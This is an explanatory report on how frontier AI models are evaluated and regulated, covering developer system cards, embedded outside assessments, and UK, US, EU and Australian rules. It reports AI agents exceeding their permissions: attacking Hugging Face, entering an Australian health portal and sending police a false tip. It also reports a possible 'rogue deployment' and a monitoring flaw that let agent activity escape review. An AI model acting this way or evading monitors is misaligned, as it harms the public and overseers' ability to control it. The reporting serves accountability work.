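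Developers profit from releasing models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public, so a finding that delayed a model could be very expensive. This can bias even honest developers. Engineers who have spent a year on a model will probably question a bad test result more closely than a good one. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for using outside testers.

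Developers also choose which results to publish. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that journalists had misrepresented the research. Before the leak, outsiders could not debate the findings because they didn't know about them.

Drug companies have the same conflict of interest and still test their own drugs. In the United States, however, they have to register most trials publicly, and the regulator can reanalyse the data on individual patients before approving a drug. The companies still do the work they are best placed to do, but they have much less control over what outside examiners see, whereas AI developers still control most of it.

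### What developers publish

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Early cards discussed some effects on society. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, had short sections on economic effects and on people relying too much on the model, as well as sections on weapons and hacking. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even jobs that require years of education, such as those in legal services, but did not estimate how many.

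*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had carried out 68% of them themselves. A few outside organisations did much of the rest, and some received money from the developers whose systems they helped to evaluate.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It checked them for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer got that result.

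Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Among the largest companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

The gap in scores between developers and outsiders partly results from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these topics, so a paper about bias scored well on bias, while a system card that left bias out scored 0. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test.

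Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. This is harder to explain away, because they had already shown that they could report these costs. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that build models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often happened only if they helped to sell the product or if regulation required them. Outsiders can't fill this gap, because working out a model's energy use requires knowing how much computing power went into it and where the data centres are.

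Reuel and colleagues left out inequality, trust and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. The low scores therefore cover the easier part of a societal assessment, the part a developer can often do before anyone has used the system.

### The developers' economists

Developers have studied work in more depth outside their system cards. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 with an analysis of about a million conversations with Claude. Software built on Claude summarised the conversations and matched them to some 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It also classified them as automation, such as a paralegal pasting in a contract and asking for a finished summary, or augmentation, such as a paralegal working through the contract with the model to refine her own version. In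 the first report, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% augmentation.

OpenAI's closest counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which company economists wrote with academics. Automated classifiers sorted more than a million messages by topic and purpose, without any person reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

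Each company has data only on its own customers. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 37% of the conversations in Anthropic's first report, while about 4% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. The categories differ, but people also seem to use the two products for different things, so neither company's records describe how people in general use AI. OpenAI's study covered only consumer accounts, not the business accounts that a firm would be most likely to use to reorganise its work.

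The records also end with the conversation, so Anthropic can't tell from them whether the paralegal's summary was correct, whether she was a student doing homework, or whether her firm later hired fewer paralegals. An applicant the firm turned away might not appear in them. Usage data become much more informative when someone combines them with employment records, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with Anthropic's data and American payrolls.

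How free company economists are to publish bad news is also disputed. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist behind the ChatGPT study, had left OpenAI. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Other people told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should address hard subjects but, as the leading developer, should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

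Outsiders can't count the studies that a company decided not to publish, so sharing the data is a better safeguard than trusting the company's economists. Anthropic publishes much of the data behind its index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such data for their finding about young workers, which a company hoping to sell Claude to employers might not have chosen to publicise.

### Testing from outside

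A third-party evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer or the state, that examines a model or developer. Most have worked by sending questions to a model over the internet and grading its replies. This can reveal what the model can do, but not how the developer trained it, what the developer's staff use it for or whether anyone monitors what it does.

Outside evaluation of an unreleased model usually requires the developer's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit METR, lists METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer and its evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. METR didn't need permission to evaluate the Chinese models because anyone can download them.

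Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and gave it private information about how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

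Outside evaluators have incentives of their own. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening discoveries about a new model attract attention in the press and on social media, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests of ability. If he is right, making evaluators more independent of developers would not by itself lead to more research on how AI affects junior hiring or loneliness.

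### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In the first, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found that changing a single software setting made the monitoring system misclassify the agents' activity, so that much of it would probably have escaped review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, uses this example to argue for working on site, because METR thought that people without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would be very unlikely to spot the flaw.

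The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

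On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that such promises leave open. Their recommendations concern the risks from developers' own use of AI.

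| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; restrictions on those agents; whether models behave as intended | All of these, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of them, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
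| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
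| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time the government |

Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. Evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, and a court might order them to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year rule for some American bank examiners. They also admit a problem that better contracts can't solve, which is that developers can avoid the risk of embarrassment by keeping evaluators out as long as the scheme is voluntary.

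Anthropic has come closer to these recommendations than OpenAI has. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

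OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring again. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

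Critics think this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

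Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers would not learn that the system had been switched off. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

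All five assessments planned at OpenAI concern whether its models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None is about jobs, political power or social life. METR's access at Anthropic would not suit a societal assessment either, because it excludes customer data, which an assessor would need to study how people use Claude.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

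More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want developers to use several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run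 a joint business group. This arrangement does not meet the letter's condition about other business. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but if the company offended Anthropic, it could lose that other business as well as the evaluation contract.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

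It helps to fund evaluators from sources other than the developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But even an evaluator with its own money needs the developer to grant access, so a developer can influence a report without censoring it. METR and Redwood said in their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stood by their conclusions.

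Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published in early October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and said that the evaluators it already knew were in control of their own conclusions and of what they published. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, and the developer usually decides first which facts to withhold.

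### A standards body funded by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would take some of these choices away from individual developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

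The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

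A shared fund would have advantages over the present system. A developer could not replace an examiner it disliked, or refuse one access to avoid embarrassment. The fund could also pay for computing power and salaries that few public agencies can match.

The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is an example. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied trading data available outside the industry and found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted certain prices for many popular shares, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. Government investigations followed, and in 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured the association for failing to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it.

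A standards body for AI could fail in similar ways. Developers would pay for it, and under Hassabis's plan they would also help design the first tests. Many of the people qualified to run it would have worked for developers or would hope to do so later. Hassabis proposes federal oversight, independent board members and, once the body has enough technical skill of its own, secret tests that developers could not train for. These measures would reduce the risk. So would publishing enough data for outsiders to check the results, as Christie and Schultz did.

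The thirty-day maximum is also short. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks just to observe how people's attachment to a chatbot changed, before analysing the results. A review shortly before release would come after the developer's staff had begun using the model, and several of the incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing.

The proposed tests cover hacking, biological weapons and other high-risk abilities, along with signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. A model could pass all of them and still lead law firms to stop training juniors. Hassabis doesn't claim otherwise, and he writes that questions about the future economy, people's values and their sense of purpose should not be left to technologists alone. He does not say who should gather the evidence needed to answer them.

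## What can governments examine, and can they stop a release?

A government can pass a law requiring developers to hand over evidence they would rather keep private. Most governments have so far relied on developers' goodwill instead, and have concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control. The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

| | What do they examine? | Who does it? | Is access compulsory? | Can they block a release? |
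|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and a few social effects, such as persuasion | AI Security Institute | No | No |
| United States (federal) | Mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons | A centre in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency for hacking | No | Not in general, but export controls took two models offline in June |
| California (New York and Illinois are similar) | Developers' own accounts of catastrophic risks | State agencies | For documents and incident reports, not for models | No |
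| European Union | "Systemic" risks, including weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation | Developers, supervised by the European Commission | Yes | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Australia (planned) | "Serious risks", not yet defined | Independent evaluators, backed by a new regulator | It would be | The plan doesn't mention it |

### Britain relies on cooperation

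The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models and study their risks. Developers choose whether to cooperate with it. British regulators can't test an AI system before its release or stop the release. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained about this in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. If the institute concluded that a new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and the developer disagreed, the institute could warn ministers, but no AI law would let them delay the release.

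On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, set out ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. No law gives officials access to models or requires developers to submit their safety claims to independent checks, produce safety evidence before a release, or report incidents. Controls on training and internal use are too weak, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. Releases that developers can't reverse, such as published weights, have too few safeguards. People harmed by AI have too little redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

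The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the regulator could demand independent checks, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

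This is a sensible division of labour. The institute's scientists could report a danger without defending a ban, and elected politicians would be responsible for the value judgment. The arrangement would fail if ministers avoided setting limits, because the regulator would then have nothing to enforce. Its reach would also be limited, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could stop a company from selling a model in the country, but it couldn't stop people from downloading model weights published abroad.

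Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. The committee had warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

Ministers seem to take the danger seriously. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the institute, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter at length. Burnham asked companies to be open about their models and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line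 in the sand*), but they could still decline.

In October the government sought stronger powers by proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that Parliament would have hardly any time to debate such broad powers. A month later, the business committee still listed the lack of legal access to models as a gap.

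Smith also worries that regulation will deprive Britain of new models. According to GovAI research she cites, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. These delays can do harm, for instance if a hospital has to wait for a model that could find flaws in its software. But Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI law, so that law can't fully explain the delays. Companies may be cautious about older rules on personal data, or may launch at home first.

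### The American testing centre

The American testing centre has had three names. President Biden's administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

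The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the federal institute for measurement and standards, houses the centre.) Developers often gave the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

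The U.S. centre's position is now precarious. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. This might bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear politicians will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry.

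The centre's duties also conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both testing models for dangers to national security and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it in two in 1974, partly because critics thought promoting nuclear power had weakened its attention to safety.

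Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary review before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify, and developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the review before release to other "trusted partners", so officials could see a model before even selected companies did. News reports described it as a review before public release. The order also rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences or approvals.

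In September leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to evaluate their models internally, hire outside auditors and give their boards a role in oversight. By November the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. A new White House task force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do next.

### How Washington took a model offline

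The American government has nevertheless stopped people from using a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, released that week, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. The directive applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

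The government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the government's action as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the government later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July.

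The episode shows that a government can act quickly without an AI law, but also that export controls are a poor substitute for one. They restrict foreigners' access, so if a developer can separate its foreign and American customers, officials have no clear way to stop a dangerous model from reaching Americans. The public did not see the evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the government prevented an attack or disrupted thousands of businesses over a minor flaw. A law written for AI could set a standard of evidence and give the developer a right to appeal.

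### State laws and Anthropic's bill

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers design their own safeguards. The state can fine them for breaking their published commitments, but it can't inspect a model on demand or stop its release.

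*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma because the law gives California evidence that can inform later laws. This approach is reasonable for risks that come with some warning, but it does little to prevent a first catastrophe. The report treats SB 53 as a first step. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how hard it is to keep expertise independent of developers.

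New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would go further. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI escaping human control.

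Anthropic has an obvious interest in shaping the rules for itself and its competitors, although this bill would let the government stop Anthropic's own products. The word "imminent" is a bigger weakness. Before release, testers might find that a model makes it much easier to design a pathogen, but they might not know whether anyone is planning to do so. If courts read "imminent" strictly, the government might have to wait until it had found a plot.

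### Europe has the strongest powers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most leading developers have agreed to follow a 2025 code of practice that explains how. The code requires them to examine four dangers in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

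Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

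A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Under the code, the developer writes a risk report before putting the model on the market and sends the report to the Commission's AI Office. The office might then need weeks to read it, ask for access and run tests, while people are already using the model. Withdrawal would still be useful against a companion chatbot that manipulated its users, but it would do little about a model with published weights.

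The Act also leaves a gap before release. Its duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so a model used only by its developer's staff in California can fall largely outside them.

### Agents that acted without permission

Several incidents in 2026 showed how much can happen during this earlier period. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test OpenAI was running on its own models. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and said OpenAI had not disclosed it adequately. Another AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

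On 10 November Australia responded with a plan for compulsory rules. Frontier developers operating there would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt when the government updates its standards

A new regulator would enforce these duties with the help of the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the government hasn't said which companies would count as frontier developers, what a serious risk is, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be.

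Even when officials can't prevent an incident, a report of it could help them. If OpenAI promptly told Australia that an agent had entered a website through a particular flaw, other agencies could fix the same flaw. But developers may hide mistakes if reporting them leads to prosecution, so the government has agreed to explore limits on how it could use such reports against the company that filed them. The limits would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it quickly.

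Better tests would be necessary even with better reporting. Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking might give it full marks, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. Officials need records of every step the agent took, and for an unreleased model those records belong to the developer.

### Do these rules cover jobs, inequality or power?

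The American state laws and Anthropic's bill are mainly about sudden disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. If AI led law firms to hire 60,000 fewer trainees, each of whom would have earned $60,000 a year, the lost wages would total $3.6 billion a year. This loss would not count, because it is neither property damage nor the result of a single incident. Australia's six duties also focus on safety and security, although a broad definition of serious risk could extend them.

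European law covers a wider range of harms to society. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The code gives examples of further risks for developers to consider, including the concentration of power and threats to democratic processes, economic security and public mental health. The Commission could use this wording to ask how a model might help a small group seize control of a state. It would be much harder to use against gradual unemployment, because the Commission would have to connect job losses to the abilities of particular models.

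The Act also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. This duty, which has not yet taken effect, covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system will affect, how it might harm them, how humans will supervise it and how people can complain.

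For example, a public employment office that used AI to rank job applicants would have to consider whether the AI might unfairly reject disabled people, which could prevent injustice. But the office would not have to consider whether AI was reducing the number of jobs available. A private law firm that stopped hiring juniors would usually not have to assess anything.

British proposals also differ in scope. *Guardrails for growth* is mostly about safety and security, whereas the human rights committee wants to prevent discrimination, protect privacy and help people challenge automated decisions. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) says some high-risk systems might need approval before release under the committee's proposals, and Parliament could ban certain uses. These measures would do more to address unequal treatment by AI systems than unequal ownership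 of AI wealth.

There is a good case for keeping the power to block a release narrow. Testers can examine whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon, and the harm from a mistake could be irreversible. If officials could also block a model because it might change the labour market, they could block almost anything useful, and established firms would lobby them to stop new competitors. But a narrow safety law can give the false impression that a model that passes its tests is harmless to society.

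### Government economists

Other parts of government do study AI's effect on jobs. In January 2026 the British government published an assessment of AI's abilities and their effect on the labour market, and announced a unit on AI and the future of work. The American government's 2025 AI plan called for a research hub on AI and the workforce at the Department of Labor, and the Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Germany's labour ministry has had an AI observatory since 2020. An Australian government agency that advises on skills concluded in 2025 that generative AI was more likely to change people's work than to replace them.

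None of these bodies can delay a model's release, and no law in the table requires a safety tester or regulator to consult them first. Their work can still lead to better training for workers or more generous unemployment benefits. It also reaches Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that MPs questioned three ministers about AI and work in July 2026. But if ministers learned that AI was closing off junior careers, they would have to propose a new policy, and the models causing this would stay on the market in the meantime.

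Giving a labour ministry a veto over each model would not solve this problem, because its economists could rarely blame a fall in hiring on any one model. They could be more useful by warning ministers which occupations and tax revenues were most at risk. That would give colleges and benefit offices time to prepare, even if it did not change the release date.

Statistical offices have an advantage over AI testers because in many countries they can legally require firms to answer certain surveys. An office could ask law firms how many juniors they had hired, which tasks they had given to AI and whether they planned to hire fewer people next year. Developers' usage records could show sudden changes in AI use between surveys. Linking these records to the survey answers would require strict privacy rules, since the combined data could reveal a great deal about particular firms and workers.

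Governments also need honest answers to their questions. In 2025 New York State began asking employers that announced large layoffs whether technology or automation was a cause. In the first months, none of the employers that filed notices ticked the box to say it was. AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but companies also had little reason to give an embarrassing explanation. Payroll records measure how many people lost jobs more reliably, but they can't show why a firm cut those jobs.

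### Could AI models need approval like drugs?

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked for better evidence and withheld approval. She could do this without proving harm because the company had to show that the drug was safe. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies.

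Governments could place the same burden of proof on AI developers. A developer would have to show, for instance, that its model's safeguards stopped skilled testers from getting help with a biological weapon. If the evidence was poor, the model would stay off the market. Under Anthropic's bill, by contrast, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous. Regulators could also require a staged release or attach conditions to an approval.

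A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition in a particular group of patients. Suppose that among 1,000 people with high blood pressure, a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes five serious bleeds. Regulators can compare these effects and decide whether the drug is worth using. But people might use a general-purpose model to draft legal briefs, write malware, learn algebra or have a romantic relationship, and regulators have no common scale for adding up the effects.

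Doctors can legally prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved, and about a fifth of American prescriptions are for such purposes. Almost every use of a general-purpose model would be unapproved in the same way, usually without a doctor or anyone else to judge whether it was suitable.

A drug's benefits and side effects also fall mostly on the same person, who can decide whether to take it. With AI, they fall on different people. A law firm's clients might pay lower fees while a graduate who has never used the model can't find a job. Drug regulators offer little guidance on how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. If a new pill made a common operation unnecessary, the FDA would assess its effects on patients, not on surgeons' employment.

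Drug regulators have some experience with harm to people outside the treated group. Farmers gave poultry the antibiotic enrofloxacin, which encouraged resistant bacteria that could infect people who ate the meat. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2005, five years after proceedings began, even though the case involved a single drug and a known biological mechanism. Connecting a particular AI model to a fall in trainee hiring would be much harder.

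Regulators could solve part of the problem by approving uses instead of whole models. The FDA already authorises AI medical devices for stated purposes, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan. A court authority could approve software for drafting briefs after testing it on real cases. Regulators would have to recheck a tool whenever its developer significantly changed the underlying model, or agree in advance which changes were acceptable.

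If governments approved AI for specific uses, they would still need a separate check for models with dangerous general abilities, because a criminal would not apply for permission to use one for hacking. Approval by use would also do little to protect junior lawyers' careers. Even if each drafting tool were accurate, safe and good for clients, the tools together could leave law firms with no reason to train beginners.

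## What can an international scientific panel add?

A national regulator has little power outside its own country, and few governments could examine a frontier model even if a developer gave them one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. An international panel could give all of them the same evidence. It could also notice problems that American or European assessors might miss. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

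### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly founded the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

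UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 places. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Some work or have worked in the industry they are assessing. For example, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. A promise of independence doesn't remove commercial interests, but these are easier to balance among 40 people than within one company's research team.

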